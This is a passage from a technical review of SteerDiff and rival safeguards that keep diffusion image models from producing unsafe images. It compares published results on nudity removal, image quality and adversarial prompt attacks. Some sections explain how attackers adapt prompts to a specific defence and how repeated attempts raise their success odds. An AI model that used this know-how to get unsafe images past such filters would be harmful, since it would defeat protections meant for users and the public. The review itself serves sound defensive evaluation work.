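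The variant probably explains much of the spread, since ESD-x depends largely on the prompt's wording and ESD-u does not. *MACE* tested both variants under the same conditions, and ESD-x left more than twice as many exposed body parts as ESD-u. The 62% implied by the revision is close to *MACE*'s result for ESD-x. The 39% in the 2024 version is worse than *MACE*'s result for either variant, so the variant alone may not explain it.

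The 2024 version also contains a second, much better result for ESD. Its table of inappropriate rates lists ESD at 10.56% on sexual content, 77% below the plain model. Zhang and colleagues took this figure from a paper by Ma and colleagues on adversarial attacks. The 2024 version therefore reports two different reductions for ESD, 39% and 77%.

SteerDiff cuts the number of nude images by 84%, from 637 to 104. ESD-u cut it by 83% in two independent tests, and *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023), which introduced SPM, reports a reduction of 85.3% for SPM. SteerDiff's large advantage over ESD in the 2024 version therefore probably comes mostly from a weak baseline. SteerDiff might still beat ESD-u in a direct comparison, but these numbers give little reason to expect a big difference on nudity.

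SteerDiff has a stronger case on the other six categories, where Zhang and colleagues leave ESD's results blank. Gandikota and colleagues had already trained an ESD model for all seven categories, using SLD's list of unsafe terms. Its rates ranged from 16% to 24%, compared with 34% to 52% for the plain model and 6% to 14% for SLD Max. *TRCE* reprints a better overall result for ESD from another paper, 12.2% compared with 35.6% for the plain model, though it could not reproduce the settings. In both results, ESD reduces the rate by a smaller proportion than SLD Max or SteerDiff does in Zhang and colleagues' tests. ESD seems to work best on one well-defined concept, rather than on a category as broad as "everything inappropriate".

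### What happens to harmless images

Zhang and colleagues' evidence that SteerDiff preserves ordinary images comes from 30,000 COCO captions. These are the scores in the 2024 version:

| Method | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 16.47 | 0.81 |
| SteerDiff | 15.45 | 0.78 |
| ESD | 15.97 | 0.82 |
| SLD Max | 18.76 | 0.75 |
| SLD Strong | 18.28 | 0.77 |

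By these figures, SteerDiff produces slightly more realistic images than the plain model, but they match their captions slightly less well. It is odd that there is any noticeable change.

If the identifier passes 99.90% of COCO captions, as in the 2025 revision, only about 30 of the 30,000 images should differ from the plain model's, so CLIP score and FID should hardly change. For 30 images to lower the average CLIP score by 0.03, each would have to lose 30 points, but the starting average is only 0.81. Even if the true drop were only 0.02 before rounding and every altered image scored zero, SteerDiff would have to alter about 740 captions. With more realistic losses, it would have to alter thousands.

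The 2024 version does not give the identifier's accuracy, so the identifier may have improved between the two versions. Zhang and colleagues may also have generated the two sets of images with different settings, or SteerDiff may change embeddings even when the identifier finds nothing. Only the last explanation would be a concern, because it would mean that SteerDiff affects ordinary prompts more than its design suggests.

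A more direct test would give SteerDiff and the plain model the same captions and starting noise, then compare the images pair by pair. If SteerDiff leaves 99.9% of captions untouched, nearly all the pairs should be identical, and its FID against the plain model's images should be close to zero. *TRCE* comes close to this test by computing FID against the plain model's images, and reports 12.18 for ESD and 16.04 for SLD on 3,000 images.

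SteerDiff's FID is lower than the plain model's, but this is not good evidence that it improves images. ESD also had a lower FID than the plain model in Gandikota and colleagues' tests (13.68 against 14.50), and they suggest this could be because COCO contains no nudity. *MACE* notes that fine-tuning to remove concepts can raise or lower FID, with no consistent pattern.

SteerDiff's advantage over SLD is more convincing, although Zhang and colleagues copied SLD's FID scores from Schramowski and colleagues, who used a different baseline. The plain model scored 14.43 in that paper, compared with 16.47 in Zhang and colleagues' table. SLD Strong therefore raised FID by 3.85 and SLD Max by 4.33, roughly twice the increases in Zhang and colleagues' table. If anything, the copied scores make SLD look better than it is. Gandikota and colleagues measured 25.29 for SLD Max instead of the published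 18.76, which also shows how much FID depends on the test setup.

A worse FID does not necessarily mean people like the images less. In Schramowski and colleagues' user study, people rated SLD's images as equal to or better than the plain model's about 63% of the time, for both Strong and Max. Zhang and colleagues observed that SLD Max tends to blur faces, which could matter a great deal for portraits but very little for other pictures.

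The revision makes the quality comparison harder to interpret because it omits the plain model's FID. It also adds SPM with an FID of 13.24. *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* reports that score for both the plain model and a model that had erased the cartoon dog Snoopy. If this is where the number comes from, it measures how well SPM preserves images after removing Snoopy, which is a much smaller change than removing sexual or violent content.

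### Removing celebrities and artists' styles

SteerDiff can also target concepts other than unsafe ones. In the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues used it to remove Elon Musk and Joe Biden from images. Their examples show that Johnny Depp, Emma Watson, Tom Cruise and Mickey Mouse remain recognisable. The steered images keep some of the original person's hairstyle and clothing. The revision repeats this description, but its figure shows the artists Vincent van Gogh and Kelly McKernan instead.

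A few examples are weak evidence compared with the tests of other methods. *MACE* erased 100 celebrities at once and checked the images with a face-recognition model. The model still identified 4% of the erased celebrities and 85% of another 100 that the method was supposed to keep. In the same test, SteerDiff's single matrix would have to handle all 100 names, and the two-person demonstration doesn't show whether it could.

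For artists' styles, the revision compares pictures before and after steering using LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. SteerDiff scores 0.46 and 0.47 on the two erased styles and 0.00 on other styles. The table leaves out ESD, although Gandikota and colleagues had published its LPIPS scores for the same two artists. ESD scored 0.35 for Van Gogh and 0.37 for McKernan, with 0.23 and 0.21 on styles it was supposed to leave alone.

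The 0.00 is what SteerDiff's design predicts. If the identifier does not flag "Pablo Picasso", the embedding stays the same, and with the same starting noise the model produces exactly the same picture. This is a real advantage over ESD, whose altered weights affect every prompt to some extent. (It also makes the drop in CLIP score on COCO more puzzling, because the same reasoning should apply there.)

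The higher scores on erased styles are harder to interpret. LPIPS measures how much a picture has changed, so a picture that turned into noise would also score well. Gandikota and colleagues also asked 13 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that a picture was by the named artist. Imitations by the plain model averaged 3.21, those by SLD 2.00 and those by ESD-x 1.12. In the supplement to *TRCE*, GPT-4o recognised Van Gogh's style in 95% of the plain model's images and 15% of ESD's, but ESD also reduced recognition of other artists' styles from 95% to 67%. SteerDiff would probably preserve those other artists' styles better, but we can't tell from LPIPS whether it removes Van Gogh's style as thoroughly as ESD does.

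## How well SteerDiff resists adversarial prompts

An adversarial prompt is one an attacker has worded to get an unsafe image past a safeguard. The attack success rate is the share of such prompts that still produce an image flagged as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues test SteerDiff against four published attacks. The 2024 version of the paper covers Prompting4Debugging (P4D) and SneakyPrompt, and the 2025 revision adds Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion.

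White-box attacks assume the attacker can read a model's weights, while black-box attacks assume the attacker can only submit prompts and look at the results. The 2024 version classifies P4D as white-box and SneakyPrompt as black-box. The revision contradicts itself on which attacks are white-box, and the terms may have added to the confusion because they don't specify which model's weights the attacker can read. MMA-Diffusion, for example, needs the weights of some model to produce its prompts, but anyone can then type the finished prompts into a different model. Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, treat MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell as black-box when they reuse fixed prompts, and as white-box when the attacker has full access to the defended model.

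### SteerDiff's attack success rates

The table gives the percentage of adversarial prompts that succeeded against each safeguard, so lower is better.

| Attack | SteerDiff | SLD Max | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4D, nudity | 25.36 | 37.25 | 55.40 |
| P4D, all seven categories | 29.16 | 30.95 | Not reported |
| SneakyPrompt | 7.5 | 8.5 | 51.0 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 27.85 | 57.5 | 52.8 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 28.8 | 83.7 | 87.3 |

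SteerDiff has the lowest attack success rate in every row, but in three of the four attacks, over a quarter of the prompts still succeed. That is a lot for a public service, where people can keep trying. At P4D's success rate of 25.36%, someone who tries four different prompts has about a 69% chance that at least one works, assuming the successes are independent.

SteerDiff has a large lead over SLD Max on MMA-Diffusion, where SLD Max lets through about three times as many prompts, and on Ring-A-Bell, where it lets through about twice as many. SteerDiff also has a substantial 12-point lead on P4D's nudity prompts. The two methods nearly tie on SneakyPrompt, where the one-point gap is two of 200 prompts (15 successful attacks against 17). Different random starting noise could easily reverse that result.

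The gap on P4D across all categories is also small, at 1.8 points. In the 2024 version, SteerDiff does better than SLD Max on harassment, violence, sexual content and shocking images, while SLD Max does better on self-harm and illegal activity. The text lists both methods as the better one on hate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that broad, ambiguous categories are harder to defend than nudity alone.

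SteerDiff can fail because its identifier misses an unsafe prompt, or because the identifier flags the prompt but the steered embedding still leads to an unsafe image. The first failure would require a better identifier, and the second a stronger or more accurate steering matrix, but the published rates combine the two.

### Whether the attacks targeted SteerDiff itself

Once a company deploys a safeguard, people look for prompts that get past it and share them, so a good score on prompts written before the safeguard existed may not last. An adaptive attack tests for this by searching for prompts that defeat the particular defence. Anyone who has the model weights could delete SteerDiff, so the realistic adaptive attacker targets a hosted service, either by testing prompts on a private copy of the system or by learning from the service's responses.

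Attacks can succeed much more often when they are adapted to the defence. Ahn and Jung tested several defences on Stable Diffusion v1.5 against four sets of fixed adversarial prompts, then against attackers with full access to the defended model. The highest attack success rate against ESD was 26.17% with the fixed prompts, but an adaptive attack called UDA succeeded 60.56% of the time. For AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder to resist attacks, the highest rate rose from 2.10% with fixed prompts to 19.72% with adaptive attacks.

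In the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues describe running P4D and SneakyPrompt with their developers' standard configurations, which were not designed for SteerDiff. Zhang and colleagues do not show an attack that optimises prompts against SteerDiff's identifier and steering matrix together.

In Ahn and Jung's results, ESD's rate was 8.50% under MMA-Diffusion and 26.17% under Ring-A-Bell, whether the prompts were fixed or the attacker had full access. This is probably because both attacks use the text encoder, which ESD doesn't change, so access to ESD's edited U-Net doesn't help the attacker. SteerDiff doesn't change the text encoder either. Unless Zhang and colleagues modified the attacks to include SteerDiff's identifier and matrix, they probably tested it with the same prompts an attacker would use against an unprotected model.

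SteerDiff's rates of 25% to 29% on three of the attacks are therefore best read as a minimum. A competent adaptive attacker should do at least as well, because they can always reuse the existing prompts, though how much better they would do is unknown.

An adaptive test can still be easy to pass, though. Ring-A-Bell's success rate against Ahn and Jung's own defence fell from 0.93% with fixed prompts to zero with full access. SteerDiff is particularly difficult to test this way because its identifier makes a yes-or-no decision, which gives many automated searches little information to guide them. A search could get stuck and produce a low success rate even if many working prompts exist, so a convincing evaluation would need several different adaptive attacks.

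### The missing baselines, and why rates from different papers can't be ranked

The revision compares SteerDiff with RACE and AdvUnlearn on I2P but leaves both out of its attack tables. The omission is odd because both were trained specifically for robustness.

The omission probably makes SteerDiff look better than it should. In Ahn and Jung's tests, fixed adversarial prompts succeeded 1.44% of the time on average against AdvUnlearn and 15.40% against ESD. Beating ESD is therefore much easier than beating AdvUnlearn, which was built to resist such prompts. AdvUnlearn's robustness did have a drawback, since its images matched harmless prompts less well than ESD's did, with CLIP scores of 23.82 and 25.30 respectively.

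AdvUnlearn's 1.44% and SteerDiff's 25% to 29% aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that AdvUnlearn is far safer. The next table shows why, giving attack success rates, in percent, for the same defences under attacks with the same names.

| Attack | Defence | Zhang and colleagues | Ahn and Jung |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | ESD | 55.40 | 26.10 |
| P4D | SLD Strong | 48.21 | 62.50 |
| SneakyPrompt | ESD | 51.0 | 0.81 |
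| SneakyPrompt | SLD Strong | 14.5 | 27.42 |
| Ring-A-Bell | ESD | 52.8 | 26.17 |
| MMA-Diffusion | ESD | 87.3 | 8.50 |

Even the ranking of methods differs between papers. ESD does worse than SLD Strong on P4D and SneakyPrompt in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but better on both in Ahn and Jung's. The ESD variant could explain part of this, and the two teams may also have used different prompts. Ahn and Jung counted only nudity, while Zhang and colleagues usually also counted anything that Q16 flagged. A success rate is therefore only meaningful when compared with other rates from the same test.

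Recent work on competing defences includes no independent test that settles how well SteerDiff resists adversarial prompts. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites SteerDiff but does not test it, and Ahn and Jung do not include it in their comparison. SteerDiff is probably harder to test because its code has not been released.

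### Newer defences on Stable Diffusion

Like SteerDiff, Ahn and Jung's own defence, DES (Distorting Embedding Space), moves unsafe text embeddings to safer places. However, DES fine-tunes the text encoder to do this, which takes about 90 seconds and adds no computation at generation time. For each unsafe prompt, training picks the least similar safe prompt, subtracts the direction associated with "nudity" from its embedding, and uses the result as the target. Another part of the loss keeps safe prompts close to their original embeddings, which SteerDiff's loss does not do. The last part makes the word "nudity" encode like an empty prompt.

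DES has no separate classifier that an attacker could fool, but its design puts less weight on preserving what the user asked for. SteerDiff is meant to turn "killed" into "saved", while DES deliberately maps an unsafe prompt to unrelated content. In one of Ahn and Jung's examples, the result is a painting of a fox.

On Stable Diffusion v1.5, fixed adversarial prompts succeeded against DES 0.52% of the time on average, compared with 78.04% without a defence. Adaptive attacks succeeded 6.47% of the time on average, and the most successful, UDA, reached 18.31%. AdvUnlearn's rate under UDA was 19.72%, so DES's lead over it looks modest under adaptive attack. The adaptive results are still stronger evidence of robustness than SteerDiff has, because DES was tested against attackers with full access to it.

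STG, the method in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, adjusts the text embedding according to a safety score for the expected image. NudeNet provides the score for nudity, and the score for violence is based on CLIP's similarity between the image and a description of violence. Because the score depends on the image, a prompt that looks harmless as text can still trigger a correction.

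STG reduced the success rate of Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts on Stable Diffusion v1.4 from 92% to between 8% and 21%, depending on its settings. NudeNet both guided the generation of these images and checked them for nudity, so the results may look better than they are. With STG, a batch of four images took 24 to 51 seconds, compared with 16 for the plain model, and memory use rose from 8 to 45 gigabytes. Lower numerical precision halved memory use and shortened generation time with little effect on safety.

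Some prompts describe something harmless that looks like prohibited content, without any openly unsafe wording. These are a basic problem for SteerDiff, because even an identifier that classified every phrase correctly could find nothing to flag. AEGIS, a defence against such prompts, locates the few attention heads through which unsafe meaning enters the image and pushes the image away from unsafe content only at those heads. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, it reduced the prompts' success rate to 0% for violence and 3% for nudity. Success rates were at most 9% for openly unsafe and adversarial prompts that AEGIS had not been designed around.

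### Newer image models

Safeguards for newer, transformer-based generators increasingly act inside the generator as well as on the text.

Xue and colleagues' defence, SafeDIG, works on these diffusion transformers. It trains sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features, on the differences between safe and harmful versions of a prompt. It then uses a scoring rule to choose where in the network to intervene, and either pulls the activity towards a safe pattern or pushes it away from harmful features.

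Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) developed Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT), which uses a small neural network to move unsafe activity in a generator's later layers towards safe activity. Its training includes a penalty for changing activity that is already safe. An optional gate restricts the correction to activity that resembles known unsafe examples.

The next table gives each defence's results on newer models. The rows use different prompts and judges, so each "after" figure can be compared only with the "before" figure beside it.

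| Defence | Image model | Test prompts | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | FLUX.1 | Fixed adversarial prompts, nudity | 56.38 | 8.86 |
| STG | FLUX | Ring-A-Bell, violence | 89 | 30 |
| STG | Stable Diffusion 3 | Ring-A-Bell, violence | 88 | 32 |
| STG | SDXL | Ring-A-Bell, violence | 96 | 23 |
| SafeDIG | FLUX.1 Dev | I2P | 24.74 | 11.51 |
| SafeDIG | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | I2P | 45.71 | 25.69 |
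| CAT | Z-Image | Openly unsafe prompts | 33.91 | 6.96 |
| CAT | Infinity | Openly unsafe prompts | 31.74 | 4.78 |

Only the DES and STG rows involve adversarial prompts. Ahn and Jung's abstract gives 9.47% for DES on FLUX.1, but the four rates in their table average 8.86%. The adaptive results for DES above are from Stable Diffusion v1.5, so its low rate on FLUX.1 could rise under an attack aimed at DES. CAT's low rates were measured on prompts that openly state the unsafe content, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive prompts may bypass it.

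The SafeDIG figures are shares of images. Xue and colleagues generated ten images per prompt, and the share of prompts that gave at least one unsafe image is much higher. SafeDIG reduced that share from 53.97% to 38.01% on FLUX.1 Dev and from 77.79% to 55.36% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. A user who runs the same prompt ten times therefore has a much higher chance of getting an unsafe image than the per-image rate of 11.51%. SteerDiff's attack success rates would probably also rise with more attempts per prompt.

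Older safeguards did poorly in the same tests. Xue and colleagues adapted ESD to FLUX.1 Dev, where it reduced the share of unsafe images only from 24.74% to 23.05% and slightly raised the share of prompts that produced an unsafe image. SAFREE, which corrects the text embedding, made both measures worse. These results may understate what both methods can do, because Xue and colleagues gave the adapted versions no training data or keywords for sexual content, the category they used to test transfer.

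SteerDiff's effectiveness on newer models would depend partly on how much changing the text alone can control the image, and the evidence on this is mixed. DES changes only the text encoders, and it worked well on FLUX.1. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues applied CAT only to the text side of Z-Image, the rate of unsafe images fell to 2.17%, lower than when they steered both text and image. On Infinity, which builds images piece by piece instead of by denoising, the text-only version left the rate almost unchanged at 30.43%.

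SafeDIG's text-encoder version also gave weak results on FLUX.1 Dev. It reduced the share of unsafe I2P images to 20.51%, but 56.03% of prompts still produced at least one unsafe image, slightly more than without a defence. When Xue and colleagues adapted this version to the MMA-Diffusion dataset, the share of prompts that produced an unsafe image rose from 46.34% to 55.16%. They used the dataset's target prompts, which the adversarial prompts imitate, so this result reflects how the method handles sexual prompts more than how it resists attacks.

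Alongside CAT, Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a plain linear map with an added constant, which is very close to SteerDiff's steering matrix $W$. The linear map reduced unsafe images to 8.70% on Z-Image and 3.48% on Infinity, but it badly damaged images for ordinary COCO captions. The CLIP score fell from 0.35 to 0.25 on Z-Image and from 0.33 to 0.10 on Infinity, where the images could hardly have matched their captions. CAT scored 0.33 on Z-Image and 0.32 on Infinity.

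SteerDiff might not cause the same damage, because Chrabąszcz and colleagues applied their map across many layers inside the generator, while SteerDiff changes the embedding once and its identifier leaves nearly all COCO captions unsteered. But the result supports the earlier concern that a linear map can alter harmless input when its training never penalises such changes. On a newer model, SteerDiff would therefore need an equally selective identifier, and FLUX's two text encoders would probably each need their own identifier and matrix.
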